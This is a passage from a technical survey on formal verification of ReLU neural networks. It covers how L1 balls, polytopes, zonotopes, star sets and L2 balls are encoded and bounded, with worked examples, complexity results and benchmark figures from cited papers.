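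On the diamond, the neuron z = x₁ + ½x₂ has the values 1, −1, ½ and −½ at the corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the ReLU turns these into 1, 0, ½ and 0. This gives the upper bound y ≤ p₁ + ½p₂. The upper bound from the triangle relaxation is y ≤ ½z + ½, which allows y to reach ¾ at (0, 1). The new bound limits y to ½ there, which is the true value.

Behl and colleagues proved that this inequality, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, describes the smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph over the simplex. One upper inequality is enough because each point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in only one way. A point in a box can be an average of the corners in many ways, and an exact description over a box needs exponentially many inequalities. The result is consistent with the barrier that Salman and colleagues found, because that barrier applies to relaxations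 of the ReLU alone, while this relaxation treats the weighted sum and the ReLU together.

The bound is exact only for a single neuron in the first layer. For later layers, the method finds the largest possible sum of a layer's outputs and treats the outputs as lying in a simplex of that size. The sum of the first layer's ReLU outputs is a convex function of the input, so its maximum is at a corner. In the running example the maximum is 2, at (0, 1). The simplex y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 also contains (2, 0), although y₁ never exceeds 1 on the diamond. The method therefore also keeps the triangle's upper line and uses gradient steps to choose a mixture of the two. The new inequality doesn't improve the bound in the running example, because every corner puts z₁ and z₂ at an end of their range, where the triangle is already exact. Linear bound propagation already gives 0.3.

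Behl and colleagues compared the two relaxations on image classifiers, using the full MNIST test set of handwritten digits and 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Most of the networks were trained against L1 attacks. Both methods ran on a graphics processor for about 0.05 seconds per image and used the same bounds for the hidden neurons. The table gives the share of images that each method proved safe and the accuracy under an attack, which is an upper limit on the share that is actually safe.

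| Network | Radius | Accuracy under attack | Triangle | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, big | 0.2 | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

The gain was as large as 14.4 percentage points, but it was small on the deep network, and most images in three of the four rows remained unproved. A commercial solver that found the exact optimum of the simplex relaxation proved only slightly more (45.2% on MNIST), so the remaining gap comes mainly from the relaxation. The solver took 72 seconds per image. Behl and colleagues also tested a method based on the exact description for boxes, which has to replace the simplex with a box. It proved 43.0% on MNIST in 4.45 seconds per image. None of these methods branches, so the figures measure the 2021 bounds, not what a complete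 verifier could prove.

Some input regions are simplices without involving an L1 ball. A "bag of words" model represents a text by the average of its words' vectors, so its input is a list of word frequencies, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. In a second experiment, the network identified a dish from a photograph and a recipe, and the region allowed any text made from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The share of proved cases rose from 17.9% to 42.2% for one network, but only from 1.2% to 1.3% for another, which had lost most of its accuracy under attack (down to 19.2%).

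### Cutting the ball to the pixel range

Each corner of an L1 ball puts the whole change on one input. For images, this soon pushes a pixel value out of the valid range as the radius grows. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses a radius of 12 for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Every corner of that ball changes one value by 12, so none of the corners is a valid image. The intended region is the intersection of the ball with the box of valid images.

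The auxiliary-variable encoding handles the constraints 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 easily, because each one bounds a single variable. The description by corners becomes impractical because clipping can create too many of them. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image is 0.5 and the radius is 12, each corner of the clipped region has 24 pixels changed to 0 or 1, and there are more than 10⁵² corners.

The dual-norm formula for the minimum of a linear function a·x fails too, since it spends the whole radius on the input with the largest |aᵢ|. Croce and Hein prove that a greedy rule replaces it:

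1. Sort the inputs by |aᵢ|, largest first.
2. Move the first input in the direction that lowers a·x until it reaches the end of its range, then do the same with the next one.
3. Stop when the total change reaches ε, which may leave the last input partway.

The rule is optimal because each unit of change in input i lowers the function by |aᵢ|. Using part of the radius on one input therefore lowers the function less than using it on an input that has a larger |aᵢ| and can still change.

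The difference can be large. For the grey image above, let one coefficient be 10 and the other 783 be 1. On the full ball the function can fall by 10 × 12 = 120. On the clipped ball the first pixel can move by only 0.5, which lowers the function by 5. Moving other pixels by the remaining 11.5 lowers it by another 11.5, for a total of 16.5. The formula for the full ball still gives a valid but looser bound. If the running example's inputs must stay between −0.6 and 0.6, the diamond becomes an octagon. The linear bound 1.05 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ then has its minimum at (0.4, 0.6), where it is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The true smallest margin is 0.7.

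Attacks on L1 regions face the same complication. Earlier attacks projected a candidate onto the full ball and then clipped it to the pixel range. Croce and Hein show that this method cannot reach part of the region, and that exact projection onto the region takes about as much computation and produces stronger attacks in almost all cases. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated the L1 robustness of its networks.

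### Splitting an input

When a verifier splits one input's interval, a box divides into smaller boxes, but an L1 ball does not divide into smaller L1 balls. Cutting the diamond at x₂ = 0.5 leaves a triangle above and a pentagon below. If the verifier keeps using the dual-norm formula for the whole diamond, the split has no effect on the last step, and the bound is 0.3 for both pieces.

The greedy rule solves this as well, because a split only narrows the range of one input. On the pentagon, it moves x₂ to 0.5 and uses the other 0.5 of the radius on x₁, so the same linear bound rises from 0.3 to 0.55. On the triangle, x₂ has to move by at least 0.5 to reach the piece, which leaves half the radius for further changes. The rule then gives 0.3 at (0, 1), the corner with the smallest margin.

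Cuts through the centre are simpler. Requiring x₂ ≥ 0 removes the corner (0, −1) and creates no new one, so the verifier can set q₂ = 0 and keep the simplex form. But only the first cut on each input can pass through the centre, and later cuts create new corners.

### Few-pixel regions

An L0 region limits how many inputs may change but not by how much. Even if each input is also bounded, as pixels are, the region is a union of boxes, one for each set of inputs that may change. An MILP needs a binary variable per input to express this union, whereas an L1 ball needs only the continuous variables tᵢ.

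For 5 pixels out of 784, the union has about 2.4 × 10¹² boxes. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) bounds whole groups of pixel sets at once instead of checking the boxes one by one. It splits the groups it cannot prove safe and gives an MILP solver only the undecided sets of 5 pixels. At 5 pixels it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier.

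## General polytopes: linear constraints that tie inputs together

A box limits each input separately, but real inputs often depend on one another. Two sensors that measure the same quantity should agree within some tolerance, the 10th percentile of a data set cannot exceed the 90th, and the items in a budget cannot add up to more than the total. A region that omits these constraints may contain counterexamples that could never occur.

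Each of these conditions is a linear inequality, such as x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.1, x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 100. Together they have the form Cx ≤ d, where the matrix C has one row for each inequality and one column for each input. Such regions are common in control. *Fit-LRP* (2026) lists obstacle avoidance and controller stability proofs among their sources.

Each row of C adds one linear constraint and no binary variables, so the query stays in linear real arithmetic. The network already contributes several constraints per undecided ReLU, so a few more barely affect an exact solver. Bound propagation is affected more, because its last step relied on a formula for norm balls that has no equivalent for general polytopes.

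### One constraint added to the box

Suppose the two inputs of the running example lie between −1 and 1 and also satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. The new constraint cuts the corner (1, 1) off the square and leaves a pentagon with two new corners, (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). The margin m = 1.8 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is concave, so its minimum is at a corner:

| Corner | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
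|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The minimum rises from −0.2 to 0.05, so one linear constraint turns "unsafe" into "safe".

Intervals alone cannot prove this. On the pentagon, x₁ and x₂ each still range from −1 to 1, so the smallest box around the pentagon is the original square, which contains the counterexample (1, 1). A method that keeps only an interval for each input can't prove a lower bound above −0.2, however precisely it treats the network.

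Splitting the square into smaller boxes and discarding those outside the pentagon works here, but the boxes along the slanted side must be small. The margin is 0 at (0.6, 1), so any box that contains (0.5, 1) must end before x₁ = 0.6. The closer the slanted side lies to forbidden inputs, the smaller the boxes must be. *Fit-LRP* warns that this sharply increases the number of cases and that the search may not terminate. To avoid this, it minimises the final linear bound exactly over the polytope, using small linear programs.

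### The linear program and its dual

Over a polytope, the last step of bound propagation is a linear program. Many bounding methods assume that this step is easy. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) assumes that the input region is convex and that linear functions are easy to optimise over it, and attributes the same assumption to *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018).

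A Lagrangian dual makes the step cheap again. Let the region be the part of a box where Cx ≤ d, and let the box have midpoint x₀ and half-widths wⱼ. To bound a·x + b from below:

1. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each row of C.
2. For every x in the region, each entry of Cx − d is at most 0, so λ·(Cx − d) ≤ 0. Adding this term can only lower the value: a·x + b ≥ a·x + b + λ·(Cx − d).
3. The right-hand side is again linear in x, with coefficients v = a + Cᵀλ and constant b − λ·d. Its minimum over the whole box follows from the dual-norm formula:

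D(λ) = v·x₀ − (w₁|v₁| + … + wₙ|vₙ|) + b − λ·d.

Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop improving them at any time. Setting λ = 0 gives the bound for the box alone. If the region isn't empty, the best multipliers give the exact minimum of the linear program. If it is empty, D(λ) can grow without limit and the verdict is "safe", as a later section explains. Without the box, v·x has no lower limit whenever v is nonzero, so most choices of λ give no bound. A verifier that receives only Cx ≤ d can first compute a box by solving two linear programs per input.

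Step 2 never uses the fact that the function is linear, so it also applies to the margin itself. With λ = ½, the pentagon is safe if m + ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is positive on the whole square. This function is concave too, so the four corners settle the matter:

| Corner of the square | m | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | m + ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.05 |
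| (1, −1) | 1.8 | −1.5 | 1.05 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.8 | −3.5 | 0.05 |

The smallest value is 0.05, which equals the true minimum on the pentagon. For most networks, no multiplier makes the bound equal the true minimum, and there are too many corners to check, so verifiers apply the dual to linear bounds instead.

In linear bound propagation, the constraint lowers the upper limit of z₁ from 2 to 1.5 and restricts the final minimisation.

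| Neuron bounds from | Final minimum over | Bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Square | −0.7 |
| Square | Pentagon | −0.575 |
| Pentagon | Square | −0.414 |
| Pentagon | Pentagon | −0.325 |

Using the constraint twice gives the best bound, but the verifier still has to split on the second ReLU. The bound is 0.3 when that ReLU is off and −0.057 when it is on. Splitting the case where it is on by the state of the first ReLU gives bounds of 0.05 and 0.8. All three remaining bounds are positive, so the pentagon is safe.

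### Equality constraints

Some inputs must satisfy linear equalities, such as currents that meet at a junction and add up to zero, or shares of a whole that add up to one. An equality Ax = b confines the inputs to a flat set of lower dimension. Linear arithmetic handles equalities as well as it handles inequalities. In the dual, the multiplier of an equality may have either sign, because the term it adds is zero on the region.

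Solving the equalities before verification usually works better. Ten inputs with three independent equalities leave seven free variables, and the substitution merges into the first layer, as the corner weights of the L1 ball do. On the square with the condition x₁ + x₂ = 0, for example, setting x₁ = −t and x₂ = t, with t between −1 and 1, gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2t. The first ReLU disappears, and plain intervals then give m ≥ 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, the exact minimum. Keeping both inputs and using a multiplier only in the final minimisation gives a lower bound of −0.2 at best, because the neuron bounds are still computed over the whole square.

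Boxes in the original input coordinates represent equality constraints poorly. However often the verifier splits, every box with positive widths that meets the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 also contains points off the line.

### Zonotopes and star sets

The same kind of substitution helps when inputs are linked only approximately. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, work with zonotopes, which are sets of the form

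x = c + Gβ, with every coefficient βᵢ between −1 and 1.

A zonotope is thus the image of a box under a linear map. (A shift by c is included.) Suppose that in the running example the second sensor repeats the first to within 0.1, and the first ranges from −0.8 to 0.8:

x₁ = 0.8β₁, x₂ = 0.8β₁ + 0.1β₂.

This region is a thin parallelogram. Substituting its expression in β into the first layer gives z₁ = 1.6β₁ + 0.1β₂ and z₂ = 0.1β₂. Any verifier that accepts boxes can check the modified network over β. Interval propagation gives m ≥ 1.8 − 1.7 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is the exact minimum. On the smallest box around the parallelogram, where |x₁| ≤ 0.8 and |x₂| ≤ 0.9, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.75.

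Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so the pentagon is not one. A constrained zonotope adds linear constraints on the coefficients, Cβ ≤ d, and can represent any convex polytope. These constraints remain in the query, so the verifier again needs a linear program or a dual.

Star sets have the same structure, a polytope of coefficients and a linear map. The verification tool *NNV* (2020) is built around star sets rather than polytopes in inequality form because linear maps and cuts are easier to compute on them. To pass a star set through a linear layer, the tool multiplies the map by the weights and leaves the constraints unchanged. With the inequality form, it would have to eliminate the old variables whenever the weight matrix has no inverse, which can greatly increase the number of inequalities. A cut such as z₁ ≥ 0 adds one row to the constraints on the coefficients. An exact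 analysis uses such cuts to split a star set in two at each undecided ReLU, while an approximate one keeps a single set and adds a coefficient bounded by the ReLU's triangle.

Finding a neuron's exact range over a star set still requires solving linear programs. *NNV* solves fewer of them by first estimating the ranges from intervals for the coefficients. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star-set analysis of the ACAS Xu networks was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex and over 70 times faster than the same group's polyhedron-based method. These comparisons are old, and in the 2024 competition NNV proved 70 ACAS Xu properties while α,β-CROWN proved 138.

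A user whose tool accepts only boxes can also handle a general polytope by moving the constraint to the output. The pentagon is safe exactly when every point of the square satisfies m > 0 or x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0. The first layer can compute x₁ + x₂ + 2, which is never negative on the square, so ReLUs pass it on unchanged. The network then outputs the larger of m and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The minimum of this output over the square is 1/30, so the verdict is "safe". This method makes the network larger and the margin smaller.

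### Clipping with linear constraints

Linear constraints on the inputs also arise during the search, even when the user specifies a box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints from two sources. The first is a linear lower bound on the margin. Inputs where this bound is positive are safe, so only those where it is 0 or less need more work. The second is a split on a ReLU, which limits the value of a neuron. Because that value has linear bounds in terms of the inputs, the split also gives a linear constraint on the inputs.

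Relaxed clipping, the method that needs less computation, uses these constraints to shrink the box. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that give this one the widest range, then solves for its limit. On the square, the linear bound 0.3 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ is positive unless x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1.2. Since x₁ is at most 1, any remaining counterexample has x₂ ≥ 0.067, and the verifier can discard more than half of the square without a split. For a single constraint, this method gives the tightest possible box. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, that box is the whole square, so relaxed clipping doesn't shrink it.

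Complete clipping instead improves the neuron bounds directly with the Lagrangian dual. With one constraint, D(λ) is concave and piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where an entry of v changes sign. Sorting these points finds the exact maximum in O(n log n) time, much like the greedy algorithm for the fractional knapsack problem. For the bound 0.3 − ¼x₁ − ¾x₂ on the pentagon, the slope is ½ up to λ = ¼ and −1.5 just after it, so the maximum is at ¼, where D is −0.575. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, so it may not reach the exact minimum, but the bound remains valid.

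Zhou and colleagues measured both methods on competition benchmarks that verifiers solve by splitting the inputs. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties that each method proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 3.12 million, 151 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
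| nn4sys (networks for computer systems) | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.69 million, 1,194 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, cutting them by 96% on lsnc, but it took longer than no clipping on nn4sys. The number of proved properties rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other two benchmarks.

The gain was larger on harder control tasks, where the region is the part of a large box in which a stability function takes values in a narrow band. For a model of a quadrotor drone, the verifier without clipping timed out after three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

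The team also compared complete clipping with the commercial solver Gurobi on a hard ACAS Xu property. Gurobi, limited to 10 simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with a similar average error (0.00085 against Gurobi's 0.0007). The paper's table lists these times as averages "per call" over 30 million calls, but at that rate Gurobi would have needed more than two years. The main text's label, "per round", fits better, since each round handles many small problems together on a graphics processor. Google's solver PDLP, which also runs on graphics processors, returned no valid bound in 38% of cases with 20 iterations.

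All the constraints in these tests came from the search or from the property. The algorithms accept linear constraints from any source, so they would also accept a user's polytope, but the experiments don't measure performance on such polytopes.

### Exact and approximate bounds on a polytope

Koller and colleagues use polytopes in a similar way. They pass a zonotope through the network, and because the input and output sets share coefficients, the condition for a forbidden output becomes a linear constraint on the input coefficients. The verifier keeps only the part of the input region that satisfies this constraint. On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, though the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds.

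After each cut, the verifier needs an interval for every coefficient. Computing exact intervals takes two linear programs per coefficient. The approximate method treats one constraint at a time, as relaxed clipping does, and repeats this up to four times. Its intervals can be much wider than the exact ones. On the square, for example, the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ together imply x₁ ≤ ½. Either constraint alone still allows x₁ = 1, so the approximate method leaves the interval for x₁ unchanged, no matter how often it repeats.

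In the experiment, exact intervals barely reduced the number of subproblems and made verification much slower. Both versions proved all of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, which all concern the benchmark's first property, with an average of 277.0 subproblems for exact intervals and 277.6 for approximate ones. With the time limit switched off, verifying a whole instance took an average of 823.3 seconds with exact intervals and 1.0 second with approximate ones. The linear programs for the exact intervals could not make good use of the graphics processor. ACAS Xu has only five inputs and its regions start as boxes, so the result may not carry over to a region that already has many slanted sides.

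## L2 balls: one quadratic constraint and the decision problem it creates

The L2 ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x for which

d₁² + … + dₙ² ≤ ε², where d = x − x₀.

Auxiliary variables turned the L1 ball's absolute values into linear inequalities, but they can't do the same for these squares.

### Why linear constraints cannot describe the ball

No finite set of linear inequalities can describe an L2 ball in two or more dimensions. If one did, at least one inequality would hold with equality at each point of the surface, since otherwise a small step outwards would still satisfy them all. The surface has infinitely many points, so some inequality would hold with equality at two of them, and therefore also at their midpoint. But the midpoint lies strictly inside the ball, so a short step from it in some direction would violate the inequality without leaving the ball, which is a contradiction.

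Linear constraints with auxiliary variables still can't describe the ball exactly, because they define the projection of a higher-dimensional polytope, which is also a polytope. Adding binary variables gives a finite union of polytopes. If that union equaled the ball, one of its polytopes would contain infinitely many of the ball's surface points. No surface point lies between two other points of the ball, so each of these would be a corner of that polytope, which has only finitely many corners.

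The query for an L2 ball therefore has to leave linear real arithmetic.

### General solvers for polynomial constraints

In 1948, the logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides the truth of any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". The L2 query has this form, so it is decidable, but Tarski's own algorithm is far too slow to use.

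In 1975 George Collins introduced a more practical method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It cuts the space of variables into cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, and tests one point from each cell. For the polynomial x₁² + x₂² − 1 it produces 13 cells. The method first cuts the x₁ axis at −1 and 1, where the circle begins and ends. There are five cells above the interval between these two points, three above each point, and one above each outer interval. The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which rules the method out for images. The solver Z3 reduces the work by computing only the cells around points that its search has already tried.

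Better bounds exist in theory. James Renegar showed that, for any fixed number of variables, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution. *Complexity, Exactness, and Rationality in Polynomial Optimization* (Bienstock, Del Pia and Hildebrand, 2020) cites this result and describes the algorithm as quite complicated.

The solver dReal, by Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke, is exact only up to a tolerance δ that the user chooses. It splits the box of possible values into smaller boxes and discards those in which interval arithmetic rules out a solution. If dReal returns "unsat", the formula has no solution. If it returns "δ-sat", the formula has a solution once every constraint is loosened by δ. Solvers with this guarantee are called delta-complete. In the running example, the network is safe on the ball with squared radius 1.295,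 with a minimum margin of about 0.0007. At δ = 0.001, dReal may still return "δ-sat", because the loosened condition m ≤ 0.001 has a solution in the ball. With a small enough δ, dReal returns "unsat" but needs more splits.

### Cones and cuts in mixed-integer solvers

Commercial MILP solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX accept convex quadratic constraints, so a user can give them the query as an MIQCP. One standard form for the ball is a second-order cone constraint, ‖v‖₂ ≤ t, where v and t are linear expressions in the variables, here x − x₀ and the constant ε. A problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and constraints of this kind is a second-order cone program. *Solving second-order conic systems with variable precision* (2011) names interior-point methods as the most efficient algorithms for such programs. These methods approach the optimum through the inside of the region, whereas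 the simplex method moves from corner to corner. They return a floating-point approximation.

At each step of branch and bound, the solver can solve a cone program or replace the ball with linear cuts. For any point p, the fact that ‖x − p‖₂² is never negative gives ‖x‖₂² ≥ 2p·x − ‖p‖₂². Every x in the unit ball around the origin therefore satisfies

2p·x ≤ 1 + ‖p‖₂².

On the box, the running example has its minimum margin at (1, 1), which is outside the disc. With p = (1, 1), the cut becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, and the part of the box that satisfies it is the pentagon from the previous section. The minimum margin on the pentagon is 0.05, and the pentagon contains the disc, so this one cut proves the disc safe.

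In harder cases, the solver minimises again, checks whether the new point lies in the ball, and adds another cut if it doesn't. It stops when the point's distance from the centre exceeds the radius by less than a numerical tolerance, so its counterexample can lie slightly outside the ball. A "safe" verdict still covers the whole ball, because the cuts never remove any part of it (apart from rounding errors).

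A solver that accepts products can also do without the big-M encoding. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, write y = ReLU(z) with a binary variable σ as

y = σz, (σ − ½)z ≥ 0.

This encoding gives z ≥ 0 and y = z when σ = 1, and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 when σ = 0. It uses no neuron bounds. But if σ may take any value between 0 and 1, as in the first step of branch and bound, the product σz is not convex. The solver then needs a relaxation of the product, and the usual one depends on bounds for z. Sbihi and colleagues use the encoding to compute the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region that may be a ball. They report no numerical results.

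### Moving the distance into the objective

Tjeng and colleagues avoid the quadratic constraint by minimizing the squared distance from x₀ over all inputs that produce a forbidden output. The constraints remain linear and only the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Unlike the L1 version, this encoding needs no auxiliary variables for the norm.

The ball is safe exactly when the smallest squared distance to a forbidden input exceeds ε². A solver that only has to decide whether the ball is safe can stop early, when its lower bound on the squared distance exceeds ε² or when it finds a forbidden input inside the ball.

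The big-M constants still require a bounded region, and the box around the ball is enough. In the running example, adding the box's limits changes the nearest forbidden input from (0.36, 1.08), at squared distance 1.296, to (0.6, 1), at squared distance 1.36. The verdict doesn't change, because the box contains the whole disc.

The method is much slower for L2 than for the other norms. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) cites solving times of 100 to 1,000 seconds for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

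### The nearest unsafe point on one linear piece

Call an input unsafe if its output is forbidden, whether or not it lies in the ball. With a fixed activation pattern, the unsafe inputs form a polyhedron, because linear inequalities describe both the pattern and the forbidden outputs. Finding the one nearest to x₀ is a convex quadratic program. The running example has four patterns:

| ReLU of z₁ | ReLU of z₂ | Unsafe when | Nearest unsafe point | Squared distance |
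|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | ½x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ 1.8 | (0.36, 1.08) | 1.296 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8 | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.62 |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁ ≥ 3.6 | (−1.8, 1.8) | 6.48 |
| off | off | never | none | none |

The smallest squared distance is 1.296, which is greater than 1, so the disc is safe. The square root of 1.296 is 1.138, the threshold radius from the first section.

Every number in the table is rational because the nearest point solves a system of linear equations. That point lies on some face of the polyhedron, where certain inequalities hold with equality, and it is the foot of the perpendicular from x₀ to the flat set that these equalities define. If the weights and x₀ are rational, so is the solution, and the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1979 that convex quadratic programs can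 be solved in polynomial time.

### Why one ball stays in NP

These facts put the query for a single L2 ball in NP, provided that x₀, ε² and the network's weights are rational:

1. Guess the state of every ReLU.
2. Find the nearest unsafe point with that activation pattern.
3. Accept if its squared distance from x₀ is at most ε².

Steps 2 and 3 take polynomial time, and some guess succeeds exactly when the ball contains a counterexample. This argument adapts Sälzer and Lange's proof for linear regions by replacing the linear program with a quadratic one.

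Two general theorems support it. The first, which Bienstock and colleagues attribute to Stephen Vavasis, is that if linear inequalities and one quadratic inequality, all with rational coefficients, have a common solution, they have a rational one of polynomial size. *Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* (Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro, 2014) extends this result to problems in which some variables must be integers. The big-M encoding with the squared distance as its objective is a problem of this kind.

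The procedure above assumes non-strict constraints, such as m ≤ 0 for a forbidden output. If only m < 0 is forbidden, the nearest point of the polyhedron may be acceptable. In the running example, the ball with squared radius 1.296 touches the line m = 0 at (0.36, 1.08) and is safe under the strict constraint. If the strict constraints have a solution and the squared distance is below ε², the ball contains a counterexample close to the nearest point. If the squared distance equals ε², the nearest point is the only candidate, and the verifier can test it directly.

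The query is also NP-hard, so a ball is no easier than a box in the worst case. The ball with squared radius n around the origin contains the box from −1 to 1. A user can turn a query about the box into one about the ball by making the network output the largest of m and the n numbers |xᵢ| − 1, which is at most 0 only for unsafe inputs inside the box. The previous section moved a polytope's constraint to the output in the same way.

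### Irrational minima and several balls

The minimum margin is harder to write down than the verdict because it can be irrational, as it is on the disc. A verifier can find it to any accuracy by testing rational thresholds. The nearest input to the centre with m ≤ 0.2 is at squared distance 1.6²/2.5 = 1.024, so it lies outside the disc. For m ≤ 0.22, the squared distance is 1.58²/2.5 = 0.99856, so the input lies inside. The minimum margin is therefore between 0.20 and 0.22, and each further test can halve the interval.

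With several L2 constraints, even the verdict becomes harder. Suppose an input consists of k groups of numbers, for example an image and a sound recording, and each group must stay within its own L2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Take a margin with no ReLUs, c − a₁·x₁ − … − aₖ·xₖ, where xᵢ is now a whole group. By the dual-norm formula, its minimum is

c − ‖a₁‖₂ − … − ‖aₖ‖₂.

If the weights are whole numbers, each norm is the square root of a whole number, and the query is to decide whether a sum of k square roots is at least c. Squaring both sides removes the root when there is one ball, but with several balls it leaves products of roots, and removing them all by repeated squaring can make the expression exponentially long.

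Computing the roots numerically instead may take many decimal places, because the sum can be very close to c. With a₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = (1, 2) and c = 3.65, the sum is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65028, so the margin is just below zero. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits always suffices for such comparisons, and it is not known whether they belong to NP.

The same difficulty affects second-order cone programs in general, which include problems over the intersection of several ellipsoids with a polytope. Bienstock and colleagues note that some of these programs have only solutions that need exponentially many digits, and others have only irrational solutions. For example, the constraints t² ≤ 2 and ‖(1, 1)‖₂ ≤ t have the single solution t = √2. With the constraints x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁², x₃ ≥ x₂² and so on, x₂₀ has more than 157,000 digits. A bounded input region rules out this chain but not the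 sum of square roots.

Bienstock and colleagues also describe polynomial-time methods for a fixed number of quadratic constraints. They note that the analysis doesn't apply to two quadratic inequalities together with arbitrarily many linear ones. An activation pattern contributes one such linear inequality per ReLU. If the number of inputs is fixed and the region is bounded, their result places the problem in NP, so the open question matters mainly for networks with many inputs.

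As of January 2025, the general question was still open. *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (2025) analyses second-order cone feasibility through semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is an n-by-n matrix. It quotes a worst-case time bound of the form n to the power O(n²), which is exponential. In practice, interior-point solvers routinely solve large cone programs to within a tolerance.

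### Walking from one linear region to the next

An MIQP solver doesn't use the geometry of a ReLU network directly. A small ball around x₀ may touch only a few of the network's linear pieces, and a verifier can explore those outwards from the centre. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, do this with an algorithm called GeoCert, which computes the exact distance from x₀ to the nearest unsafe point:

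1. Start with the linear piece that contains x₀. Compute the distance from x₀ to each of its facets, and put the facets in a queue with the nearest one first.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue. If it lies on the boundary of the unsafe inputs, its distance is the answer.
3. Otherwise, move to the piece on the other side of the facet, add that piece's facets to the queue and return to step 2.

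For the L2 norm, each distance is the solution of a convex quadratic program. Crossing a facet normally switches a single ReLU.

In the running example, the creases of both ReLUs pass through the origin, so GeoCert reaches all four pieces at distance 0. The queue then holds three boundary facets, at distances of about 1.138, 1.273 and 2.546, and the algorithm returns 1.138.

The method relies on the pieces of a ReLU network meeting along whole faces, so that their union has no more boundary parts than the pieces have facets. Intersecting the pieces with the range of valid pixel values preserves this property. Jordan and colleagues prove that the union of k arbitrary polytopes can have a boundary with at least a constant times kⁿ⁻¹ convex parts, which would be far too many to check.

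GeoCert still has to visit every piece that the final ball touches. To reduce the number of pieces visited, Jordan and colleagues order the queue by distance plus a second term, the margin divided by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. This moves pieces where the classifier is confident to the back. The algorithm then starts with a nonzero lower bound on the radius, which rises as it runs, and a user can stop at any time and keep the current bound.

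Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images with small networks trained to tell 1s from 7s. For L2, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds on average on a network with 70 hidden neurons, compared with 4.0 seconds for the mixed-integer method. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds and the mixed-integer method took 5.8. The team acknowledges that mixed-integer solvers are usually faster at finding the exact distance.

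Neither method finished within five minutes on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, but GeoCert had better lower bounds on all five images shown. On the first image its bound was 2.251, compared with 2.0 for the mixed-integer method. Part of this advantage comes from the test setup, in which the mixed-integer method tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and couldn't return a value between them.

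#### Replacing the quadratic programs with projections

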